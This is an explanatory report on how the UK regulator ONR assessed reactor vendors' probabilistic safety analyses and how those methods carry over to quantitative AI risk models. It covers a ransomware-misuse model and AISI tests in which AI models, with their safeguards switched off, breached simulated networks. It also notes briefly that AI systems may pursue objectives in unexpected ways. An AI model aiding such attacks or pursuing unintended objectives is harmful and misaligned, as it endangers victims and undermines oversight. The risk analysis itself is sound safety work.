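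In its consultation document, ONR promises flexibility to use "deterministic, probabilistic, or combined methods where appropriate", and says that better monitoring and analysis now allow less conservatism. It presents the new principles as part of its response to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. For natural hazards, for example, draft principle EHA.5 would let a dutyholder replace the traditional design frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year with one between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, or justify a different approach based on the risk framework.

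A dutyholder may replace conventional DBA only if it shows that its method achieves the same purpose and assures inspectors that the safety outcome is equivalent. The 2014 edition already allowed other approaches on similar terms, so how much changes will depend on what evidence of equivalence inspectors accept, particularly from a dutyholder that relies mainly on a low risk estimate.

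## What the regulator found in reactor vendors' analyses

Generic design assessment (GDA), which ONR and the Environment Agency have run since 2007, is usually ONR's first chance to test a vendor's PSA. Jones and colleagues explain that the regulators act as technical advisers at this stage, and that vendors can address the regulators' concerns while the reactor is still only a design. ONR publishes its assessments, so outsiders can see how it applies its guidance to real models and which weaknesses it is prepared to accept for now.

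### Queries, observations, issues and findings

For the first designs, GDA had four steps. Inspectors examined the vendor's claims in Step 2, the arguments behind them in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4. For a PSA, the evidence consists of the data and the details of how analysts applied their methods.

Inspectors can check only a sample of a vendor's analysis. The Level 1 model for the UK EPR, the pressurised water reactor under construction at Hinkley Point C, had 168 event trees. Inspectors and their contractors studied seven in detail, along with five safety systems. According to ONR's *Step 4 Probabilistic Safety Analysis Assessment* (2011), they chose accident sequences that contributed heavily to the risk, covered different kinds of fault or had proved important in earlier PSAs.

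ONR sorts the problems it finds by how serious they are and who can solve them:

- A **query** asks the vendor for information or an explanation.
- A **regulatory observation** identifies a larger gap between the submission and ONR's expectations, and the vendor has to propose work to close it.
- A **regulatory issue** concerns a shortfall serious enough to threaten acceptance of the design.
- A **GDA issue** is a serious problem still open at the end of the assessment. ONR then gives only an interim acceptance, and nobody may start safety-related construction until the vendor has resolved the issue.
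- An **assessment finding** passes to the future licensee, usually because the answer depends on the site, the operator's choices or a later stage of construction.
- A **minor shortfall** needs no specific action.

### The UK EPR

EDF and the reactor builder AREVA submitted a PSA at all three Levels. It covered every operating state from full power to refuelling and included the spent fuel pool, fuel handling and waste tanks as well as the core. The results were below the basic safety objectives (BSOs) for Targets 7, 8 and 9.

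| Measure | Result per year | BSO per year | Result as a share of the BSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-site dose of 0.1–1 mSv | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 14% |
| 1–10 mSv | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 1.3% |
| 10–100 mSv | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.2% |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.5% |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 8% |
| Risk of death for a person off the site | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 17% |
| 100 or more deaths | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 80% |

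EDF Energy gives the total core damage frequency, excluding earthquakes, as 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. Faults in the plant's own systems account for three-quarters of it, and internal and external hazards account for the rest.

To estimate the risk of death, EDF and AREVA multiplied the frequency in each dose band by the band's highest dose and by a 5% chance of death per 1,000 mSv. The published total fits this method if every dose above 1,000 mSv is treated as fatal. On that basis, about 40% of the risk comes from the smallest releases, because they are much more frequent than the others.

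The result for 100 or more deaths has the smallest margin and a weak basis. EDF and AREVA used a 1982 study of the Sizewell reactor to decide which releases would kill that many people, and did not account for the probability of different weather. ONR asked the Health Protection Agency to calculate the consequences independently. The results broadly agreed, although the Agency's figures suggested that some releases could kill well over 100 people. Because of this agreement, ONR considered the Level 3 analysis good enough for GDA, though short of the state of the art.

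Earthquakes were the largest gap in the total. EDF and AREVA had made a seismic margins assessment, which establishes how strong an earthquake the plant can withstand, but not how often it would fail. This strength is expressed as the ground acceleration at which engineers are 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 5%. The target was 0.4 g, or 1.6 times the design earthquake, and the plant achieved more than 0.6 g.

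ONR estimated a core damage frequency by combining the strength of the weakest equipment, the electrical switchgear, with a typical British hazard curve. The result was similar to the frequencies for the other major contributors, though ONR thought it pessimistic. If the true frequency were 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year and one in nine of these accidents caused a large release, roughly the ratio in the published results, the frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths would rise to just over 10⁻⁷ a year, above the BSO.

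ONR made other rough estimates of this kind, which it called a risk gap analysis, to decide which findings to prioritise. It did not regard them as an alternative set of PSA results. The table below combines them with some estimates from EDF and AREVA.

| Gap in the UK EPR model | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Analysts studied a pipe break of 80 cm² to represent breaks of 45–100 cm² | Below 1% of core damage frequency |
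| Ventilation failures missing | Up to 6% on figures for the French EPR, possibly more on American ones |
| Fires and floods during shutdown missing | Small |
| Some event trees stop at 24 hours and leave out later cooling of the containment | Moderate |
| Shared data ignored for leaks that bypass the containment | Moderate effect on large releases, at worst |
| Earthquakes missing | As large as other major contributors |

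### Borrowed calculations and missing documents

Many of the calculations behind the UK EPR's success criteria came from the Finnish EPR, Olkiluoto 3. They assumed a thermal power of 4,300 megawatts, whereas the UK design had 4,500. ONR found that the difference had little effect in the one type of fault it tested, but warned that it might matter more across a wider range of faults. The future licensee therefore has to confirm that the Finnish assumptions hold for the British plant, or justify different ones.

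EDF and AREVA had also simplified the test for core damage. Analysts normally count the core as damaged when the cladding of the hottest fuel rod reaches 1,200°C. EDF and AREVA set a limit of 600°C for an average rod, assuming that the hottest rod would then be at 900°C. ONR accepted the resulting 300°C margin for GDA, but wanted analysis to confirm that effects such as heat from cladding oxidation would not use it up.

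Some of the data were old. The frequency of grid failures and the common cause failure factors came from a 1995 European utilities' document, whose current edition no longer includes initiating event frequencies. The same common cause factors were applied to every type of component, and ONR accepted them because they were higher than the values in American databases. The higher values are a good reason to trust the total, but uniform factors cannot show whether pumps or valves need better protection against shared failures.

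Inspectors had particular trouble following the documents. EDF and AREVA had updated the model without updating the main report on it, and their logbook did not explain the changes. The companies could answer questions about the differences, but a future licensee could not have found the answers in the files. ONR raised a regulatory observation, and EDF and AREVA responded with a list of current documents, a fuller logbook that gave a reason for each change, and a procedure for controlling later revisions.

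ONR also commissioned a review of the UK EPR's Level 2 model after the Finnish regulator, STUK, warned of possible errors in how Level 2 models for the EPR added up events that cannot happen together. The review found one such error, which understated the frequency of one type of release by about 20%. That type contributed less than 0.5% of the large release frequency. EDF and AREVA corrected the error.

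### What EDF and AREVA changed

The largest change to the plant came from a regulatory issue about its control systems, which relied heavily on computers. EDF and AREVA added a non-computerised safety system as a backup and included it in the PSA with a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. ONR also asked whether the results depended on the computerised protection having a failure probability below 10⁻³ per demand when it used a single measurement, such as one pressure signal. EDF and AREVA added a further failure with a probability of 10⁻³ to each measurement in the control model. The results for the highest dose band and for 100 or more deaths still met the BSOs.

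Before the PSA reached ONR, it had influenced the design. EDF and AREVA reported that it had led them to add another feedwater pump and two diesel generators for a total loss of power, and to strengthen the isolation of pipes that could let radioactive coolant bypass the containment. ONR accepted this as clear evidence that the designers had used the PSA.

ONR also made the companies move the effect of routine maintenance from a separate sensitivity study into the main results. The risk roughly doubled while equipment was out of service, an increase ONR considered modest.

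In the end ONR raised no GDA issues about the PSA and judged the design suitable for construction in that respect. It left more than 40 findings to the licensee. Each has a project milestone as its deadline, such as the first safety-related concrete, the delivery of equipment or the loading of fuel.

### One finding at Hinkley Point C

In its first finding, ONR tells the licensee to "develop the UK EPR PSA into a fully symmetric model". The reactor has four cooling loops, but the analysts had modelled every pipe break in loop 4, at the combined frequency for all four. They had also modelled all fires in the safeguard buildings, which house safety equipment, as if they occurred in one building. ONR accepted that this would give the right core damage frequency, but not that staff could use such a model to run the plant. As with the fires in the example plant's diesel rooms, the model could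 hide the added risk when certain equipment was out for repair.

The developers of Hinkley Point C replaced the original model with a new, fully symmetric one. They built its much more detailed fault trees with the semi-automated tool described earlier. A symmetric model has to include each of the four loops separately, so building it by hand would have been slow and would have given analysts many chances to copy a mistake.

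The later models of fire, flooding and earthquakes address three other findings from 2011. The original analysis assumed that a fire or flood would disable all the vulnerable equipment in a building. This put an upper bound on the risk but did not show which rooms or barriers mattered. ONR had also asked for the margins assessment to be replaced with a seismic PSA for the actual site that included any fires or floods an earthquake might cause.

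ONR set fuel loading as the deadline for the symmetric model, and the station has not yet reached that stage. The rebuild shows how much work a single sentence in an assessment report can lead to. It also supports ONR's decision not to delay the design over the finding, since a detailed model built in 2011 would have relied on pipework and cable routes that the designers had not settled.

### Why ONR sent the AP1000 analysis back

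Westinghouse's AP1000 is a pressurised water reactor with passive safety systems. In 2011 ONR concluded that its PSA needed considerable improvement. Westinghouse had taken the success criteria from the AP600, a smaller predecessor, and had used a fire analysis method published in 1992. ONR made each of these a GDA issue, two of the 51 attached to the design's interim acceptance. Westinghouse paused the assessment until 2014.

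ONR had been more lenient about the EPR analysis, which used calculations for a Finnish plant. That plant was also an EPR, with a thermal power only about 4% lower, and inspectors could trace its calculations with help from EDF and AREVA. The AP600 was a different, smaller reactor, so equipment that could cool its core might not be enough to cool the AP1000's.

Westinghouse responded with an essentially new PSA of internal faults at full power. ONR's *Success Criteria for the Probabilistic Safety Analysis for the Westinghouse AP1000® Reactor* (2017) sets its results beside those for other accidents:

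| Contributor | Core damage frequency per year | Large release frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at power | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Internal faults at power | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Internal faults at low power and shutdown | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Not reported |
| Internal flooding | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Published total | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| BSO used for comparison | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

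Westinghouse had not calculated off-site doses. Instead, it compared the frequency of core damage with the highest dose band of Target 8, and the frequency of large releases with Target 9. This was cautious for those two comparisons, because the containment would hold back much of the radioactive material in many accidents. But Westinghouse made no comparison with the four lower dose bands of Target 8.

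Both totals are below the BSOs, but ONR judged that the plant's overall risk was likely to exceed them while remaining well within the basic safety levels (BSLs). The core damage total was only 6% below the BSO and left out external hazards, the spent fuel pool, and fires and floods during shutdown. ONR also expected the figures for internal faults to rise once a licensee corrected the shortfalls in the model.

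ONR had reached a more favourable conclusion about the EPR in 2011, accepting that the results met the BSOs even though they left out earthquakes. The difference between the two verdicts is weak evidence of which reactor is safer, because it partly reflects how far ONR allowed for risks that the vendor had not yet calculated.

### Valves, pipes and operators in the AP1000

Some of the AP1000's weak points come from its passive systems. After a leak, the plant relies on water flowing by gravity from a large tank inside the containment, and the core could melt if that tank drained. The tank also holds a heat exchanger, and Westinghouse's experts could not rule out that the exchanger's return pipe, if it broke, would whip and damage the tank.

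The PSA did not include the possibility that a pipe break could drain the tank. Westinghouse put the frequency of the break at 10⁻⁶ a year. If every break drained the tank, the frequency of this one fault would equal the BSO for the highest dose band, and the fault would contribute six times as much core damage as all the internal faults in the model combined. ONR expected the real chance of drainage to be much lower, but the result depends on the strength of a few welds. Its structural specialist raised a finding that requires the licensee to make failure of these welds as unlikely as is reasonably practicable.

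The reactor also has four large valves, opened by explosive charges, that lower its pressure so that water can flow in from the tank. One of these squib valves could fire by mistake at full pressure, and the pipework was not designed to withstand that. Westinghouse's experts concluded that the pipe would bend by 30 degrees without closing, though it might break a line from one of the two tanks that supply emergency water. Including that damage raised the core damage frequency by 1%. ONR also considered a device to prevent accidental firing and decided that the plant did not need one to meet the ALARP test.

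Inspectors were also interested in how much the plant relied on its ordinary equipment. Westinghouse attributed the low core damage frequency, about a hundredth of that for a typical pressurised water reactor, to passive safety systems and defence in depth. But when its analysts gave no credit to any equipment in the UK's safety Classes 2 and 3, the frequency rose to about 100 times the BSO. This test is extreme, because the equipment would not all fail at once, but it shows that the low frequency depends on much more than the passive systems. ONR told the licensee to take this into account when choosing engineering standards for the other equipment.

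Trials in a control room simulator did not support several of the operator responses that Westinghouse had claimed. In one case, operators would have had too little time to act if two or more squib valves had fired by mistake and the main protection system had then failed.

Westinghouse froze the design for the PSA in September 2010 and later listed about 200 design changes made since then. ONR asked for more information on 13 of them. Most had no effect on the PSA, and two raised the core damage frequency by up to 10%.

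New calculations for shutdown also showed that, in some accidents, the top of the core would briefly be uncovered before water arrived from the tank. Westinghouse suggested studying whether the valves should open earlier. ONR left a full-scope shutdown PSA to a future licensee, who must then make sure the design basis analysis uses consistent fault frequencies.

### The new fire analysis

ONR had rejected the original fire analysis because it did not represent the AP1000. Westinghouse started again with current American guidance, linked the fire analysis to its new model of internal faults, and used cable routing data where it was available. In the new results, fire was the largest known risk, accounting for 71% of core damage and 82% of large releases.

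ONR's *Probabilistic Safety Analysis for the Westinghouse AP1000® Reactor* (2017) records eight findings and seven minor shortfalls in this analysis. No single shortfall would raise the core damage frequency by more than 20%, but a 20% increase in the contribution from fire would take the plant's total above 10⁻⁶ a year. ONR thought this contribution could rise or fall as the design developed. For a few areas, it also asked for better justification of the fire detection and suppression plans, which a licensee could still change.

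The EPR's fire analysis had been far cruder than the AP1000's, but ONR had accepted it, with findings, because its assumptions were generally cautious. The AP1000's fire figure is several times higher, but the two figures cannot be compared because the analyses differ so much.

ONR closed both PSA issues in March 2017, with 12 findings on internal faults and eight on fire. The Environment Agency announced its own acceptance of the design that month in its *GDA supplement to the decision document for the AP1000® reactor design* (2017).

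### Later designs and earlier steps

Two more large reactors have since completed GDA: Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor, in December 2017, and the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000, a pressurised water reactor, in February 2022. ONR raised a regulatory issue about Hitachi-GE's PSA, and the company had to resolve it before ONR would accept the design.

For the UK HPR1000, ONR found the PSA adequate for comparison with Targets 7, 8 and 9 but left findings open. A PSA can be adequate for that comparison without being adequate for other uses. To compare a plant with a target, an inspector needs a reasonably complete total and enough margin to allow for errors. If a result is a tenth of the BSO, even a fivefold error would not change the comparison. The same error in one system could badly mislead an operator who used the model to plan maintenance. An analysis can also be as good as the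 design allows and still need work once there is a site, operating procedures and a finished layout.

The small modular reactors now in GDA follow a newer three-step procedure, and ONR can confirm its acceptance of a design only after the third step. Rolls-Royce SMR finished Step 2 in July 2024 and went on to the detailed assessment in Step 3. Holtec and GE Vernova applied for only the first two steps for their SMR-300 and BWRX-300 designs, respectively. At Step 2 the regulators look for fundamental obstacles to acceptance, so a vendor can pass with a PSA that is still far from complete.

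In the first round of GDA, a favourable early assessment of a vendor's PSA revealed little about its numbers. In HSE's *EDF/AREVA EPR Step 2 PSA Assessment* and *Westinghouse AP 1000 Step 2 PSA Assessment*, inspectors reached the same main conclusion, that the vendor's PSA techniques were consistent with the SAPs. By the end of Step 4, the EPR had no GDA issues on its PSA and the AP1000 had two. Westinghouse had used success criteria for the wrong reactor, although its method was sound.

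### Shortfalls that recur

| Analysis | Scope | Main shortfalls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR, 2011 | Levels 1 to 3, all operating states, simplified fire and flood analysis | Lopsided model, no seismic PSA, missing support systems, poor documents | Adequate for GDA, more than 40 findings |
| AP1000, 2011 | Included faults at power and shutdown, fire and flooding | Success criteria from the AP600, outdated fire method | Interim acceptance, two GDA issues on PSA |
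| AP1000 internal faults, 2017 | Levels 1 and 2, full power only | Dependent failures, operator actions, common cause data | Issue closed, 12 findings |
| AP1000 fires, 2017 | Full power only | Incomplete design detail, fire detection and suppression in a few areas | Issue closed, 8 findings |

Both vendors left some ventilation failures out of their analyses and used grid failure figures that did not come from the British grid. Neither had properly considered that a control system fault might both start an accident and weaken the response to it. Both also gave too little attention to instrument calibration errors, and relied on operator actions without enough evidence that people could perform them.

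Jones and colleagues describe similar gaps in vendors' deterministic fault lists, which often omit faults that occur during shutdown or in the spent fuel pool, and faults caused by spurious signals in control software. This suggests that the gaps begin when vendors decide which faults to study, before anyone builds a PSA.

Some of these gaps are unavoidable during GDA, when the vendor may have neither a site nor an operator. Other gaps come from reusing older work. Westinghouse could have calculated success criteria for its own reactor before 2011, and EDF and AREVA could have kept their documents consistent with their model. ONR's categories only partly reflect this distinction, because a finding may cover either kind of gap.

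Whoever builds a reactor has to deal with the findings on its design. Of the four large designs that have completed GDA, only the UK EPR is under construction in Britain. The 20 findings that ONR added on the AP1000's PSA in 2017 will stay open unless someone applies to build that reactor.

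## What carries over to quantitative models of AI risk

AI researchers have begun to adapt PSA to estimate how much harm AI systems could cause. Reactor vendors struggled to analyse designs that were still changing, and AI developers have a harder task because they may release a new model every few months and much of the risk depends on how other people use it. ONR's questions about a PSA are still a useful test of existing AI risk models.

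### Methods that borrow from PSA

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, describe a workbook that covers many risks in limited depth. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access to tools and networks, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm, and estimate the probability of each step given the one before:

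probability of harm = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors then choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands, the lowest of which covers probabilities below 1 in 10¹². The bands are meant to avoid false precision. Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest remaining estimate.

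That last rule departs from ONR's preference for best estimates. The workbook's summary also gives the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, not the total. If a system had ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the total chance would be about 1 in 100, but the summary would show the level for 1 in 1,000. A separate table lists all the scenarios, so a reader could notice the difference. Wisakanto and colleagues advise treating the results as one input among several.

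SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses a narrower and more numerical method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Its analysts build a few detailed scenarios and combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Two works from 2026 have similar aims. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report, calls for models that give the probability of exceeding a set level of harm within a set time. *CENTRY* proposes continual monitoring, with separate risk ratings for a system's data, hardware and algorithms.

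### A ransomware model step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, skilled criminal groups of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The analysts first estimated the annual loss without AI:

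| Input | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Reports on ransomware gangs, narrowed by assumptions |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time needed, records of past attacks |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.3–1.5 million for recovery, $50,000–400,000 for ransom | Industry surveys |

The remaining input is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The criminals must get in, run their code, gain administrator rights, explore the network, spread through it, collect data, stay in contact with their software, send the data out and encrypt the files. The analysts gave each step a probability, largely by judgement:

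0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

Multiplying the four inputs gives an expected loss of about $102 million a year.

An AI risk model in which harm requires every step resembles a single minimal cut set in PSA. Each step therefore has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, and halving the probability of any step halves the loss. Reactor designers use importance rankings to find weak points, but here every step ranks equally.

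To add AI, the analysts used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They asked experts how each input would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for the ransomware scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For all nine scenarios, the analysts also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five invented experts. The simulated experts' answers for the ransomware scenario gave these annual losses:

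| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Comparing the $103 million in the first row with the $102 million without AI does not measure the effect of AI, because the $102 million is a product of most likely values and the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution. Murray and colleagues compare means instead, as ONR would expect.

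The 95th percentile in that row is about 200 times the 5th. The largest cut set of the example plant had a similar spread, so the wide range alone is not a reason to reject the model.

### ONR's questions applied to the ransomware model

The analysts state openly that they counted only economic losses, and they warn that the nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. An entirely new kind of attack would need a different approach. The analysts do not estimate how much the missing parts might contribute to the total, though ONR would ask for such an estimate where possible.

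On realism, the model is biased in both directions. The analysts assumed that criminals have full use of the AI system despite its developer's safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimate. But the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower than the human experts did for quantities such as the number of attempts, which lowers the estimate. Some of the test evidence also matches the task poorly. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the analysts used a benchmark of hacking puzzles to judge how well AI would help with ransom negotiations.

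The model accounts for some shared causes of failure. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and each Monte Carlo trial takes all its values from one expert, so one person's optimism affects every input. But the results do not show what happens when many attacks succeed for the same reason, such as a flaw in widely used software. Suppose such a flaw raised the success probability to 0.32 in one year out of ten, and the probability was about 0.036 in other years. The average loss would still be $102 million a year, but about $510 million in the bad year. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an average.

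Their treatment of uncertainty has a more basic weakness. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated risk fell when the attackers gained the best AI of 2025. The simulated experts' answers included the possibility that such tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those the analysts had used for the baseline, which alone lowers the mean of a skewed distribution. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion does not account for that disagreement.

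The analysts' work received only limited independent review. One specialist checked each baseline model, and one checked all the simulated experts' estimates for implausible values. The analysts approached 43 specialists for the human study, and nine agreed to take part.

However, the working is detailed enough for outsiders to check. One of the estimates behind the figure of 200 attempts a year starts from three or four successful attacks per person. The analysts divided this by a success rate of about 10% and multiplied it by ten people to get 350 attempts per group. But most of the records they cite give attacks per affiliate, meaning a criminal group or individual that rents the ransomware. By their own figures, about 3,000 people work in 700 affiliates, so three or four attacks per affiliate is less than one per person. The same method would then give about 80 attempts per group. Using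 80 instead of 200 would reduce the expected loss without AI from $102 million to about $41 million.

### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

An analyst can easily enter a new benchmark score into the ransomware model and rerun it. But the benchmarks must still be able to distinguish between new AI systems, and recent tests suggest they can soon lose that ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results on a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's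 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this network, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs at the test. Success in all 12 gives 95% confidence that its success rate on this test is at least 78%. The rate against a real company could be lower, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an analyst who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have put the success probability close to zero.

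Estimates of the trend have changed quickly too. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Over three years, the longest interval that ONR expects between PSA updates, doubling every eight months gives a 23-fold increase, and doubling every 4.7 months gives a 200-fold one. An AI risk model therefore needs an update whenever a more capable system appears.

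### Where the comparison with a reactor weakens

Analysts usually leave sabotage out of a PSA, but deliberate attacks are the whole subject of the ransomware model. Unlike pumps and diesel generators, criminals change their methods when defences improve. If faster software updates halved the chance of getting in through a known flaw, the modelled loss would fall from $102 million to $51 million a year. But in one survey cited by Murray and colleagues, criminals used stolen passwords about as often as software flaws against firms of this size. If they switched to passwords, much of the loss would still occur, but outside the modelled scenario. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that such adaptation quickly makes models built on past data obsolete.

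The data are also much poorer than a power station's maintenance records. Criminals do not report their failed attacks, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Sources differ on what counts as an attempt. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 per criminal if SaferAI's estimate of the number of criminals is right. That source may have counted every fraudulent email or automated scan.

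Other difficulties come from AI systems themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet divide a modern neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as engineers do with the generators, lines and breakers of a power network. An AI system may also pursue its objective in ways its designers did not expect. ONR already accepts that there is no established method for estimating how often ordinary software fails, and the estimate is harder to make for AI.

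The worst outcomes are difficult to include in an expected loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for advanced AI, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so analysts could not use expected loss to compare two systems. ONR's Target 8 avoids this by setting a frequency for each band of radiation dose instead of multiplying frequency by harm. AI regulators could do something similar, but they would have to agree on the bands and frequencies.

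### No agreed risk levels and no settled rules

Current AI rules call for risk assessment but do not set such levels. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to estimate both, but accepts qualitative estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the code gives only high-level examples of risk estimates and no specific guidance on how to present uncertainty or multiple possible routes to harm.

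*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a risk estimate can change greatly depending on which event it covers. If each conversation with an AI system has a one in a billion chance of causing a serious harm, the risk looks negligible for one conversation, but the chance of at least one such harm in a year with a billion conversations is 63%. ONR avoids this ambiguity by stating whether each target applies to a single accident, a facility or a whole site.

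AI companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities rather than risks. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This threshold depends on what the model can do and leaves out the probability that anyone will use it to cause harm. Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds, but Murray and colleagues object that they do not show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether it is enough.

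*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits on expected harm for misuse risks instead. A regulator would have to decide in advance which estimate to compare with the limit. If it allowed an expected loss of $500 million a year from the ransomware scenario, the most likely value for the AI of 2025 would be well below the limit, but the 95th percentile would be more than three times higher.

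In the nuclear industry, a doubtful PSA is less of a problem because the plant must also pass design basis analysis. The nearest equivalent to that analysis in AI is the use of capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards without any estimate of probability. But AI developers have no settled list of faults that every system must withstand, and no counterpart to the single-failure rule.

A safety case could combine the different kinds of evidence, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests including risk estimates in that evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a developer may define the system's use so narrowly that the case omits real risks, and that one false claim can undermine the whole case. ONR faces the same dangers with reactors, but it can compare a safety case with decades of engineering practice.

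### How much weight rough numbers can bear

Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers, unlike a label such as "moderate risk", let experts find exactly where they disagree. The figure for attempts per group supports their argument, since a reader can trace the figure, dispute it and calculate the effect of changing it. Someone who decides to release an AI system has also judged its risk, even if nobody has written down a probability.

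The opposing worry is that a number such as $102 million looks like a measurement when much of it comes from judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A manager who sees only the total may stop asking about risks the model leaves out.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using them to set priorities instead. Comparing scenarios is usually a safer use of a PSA than relying on its absolute values. In this study, however, the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered the results most where the baseline was most skewed, so the error differs between scenarios and could change their ranking.

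A rough estimate is most useful when the decision would be the same across its whole range. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half the losses in the ransomware scenario with the AI of 2025. It would save $4.4 million a year at the 5th percentile and about $875 million at the 95th. If the safeguard cost $2 million a year, the estimate would be a good argument for adopting it, provided that criminals could not easily get round it. The estimate would help little if the cost were $50 million, which falls within the range of savings. Either way, the figures would not show that the AI system was safe to release, because they cover one crime against one size of firm. The developer would also need evidence about other misuse, the system's own behaviour and how well its safeguards resist attack.
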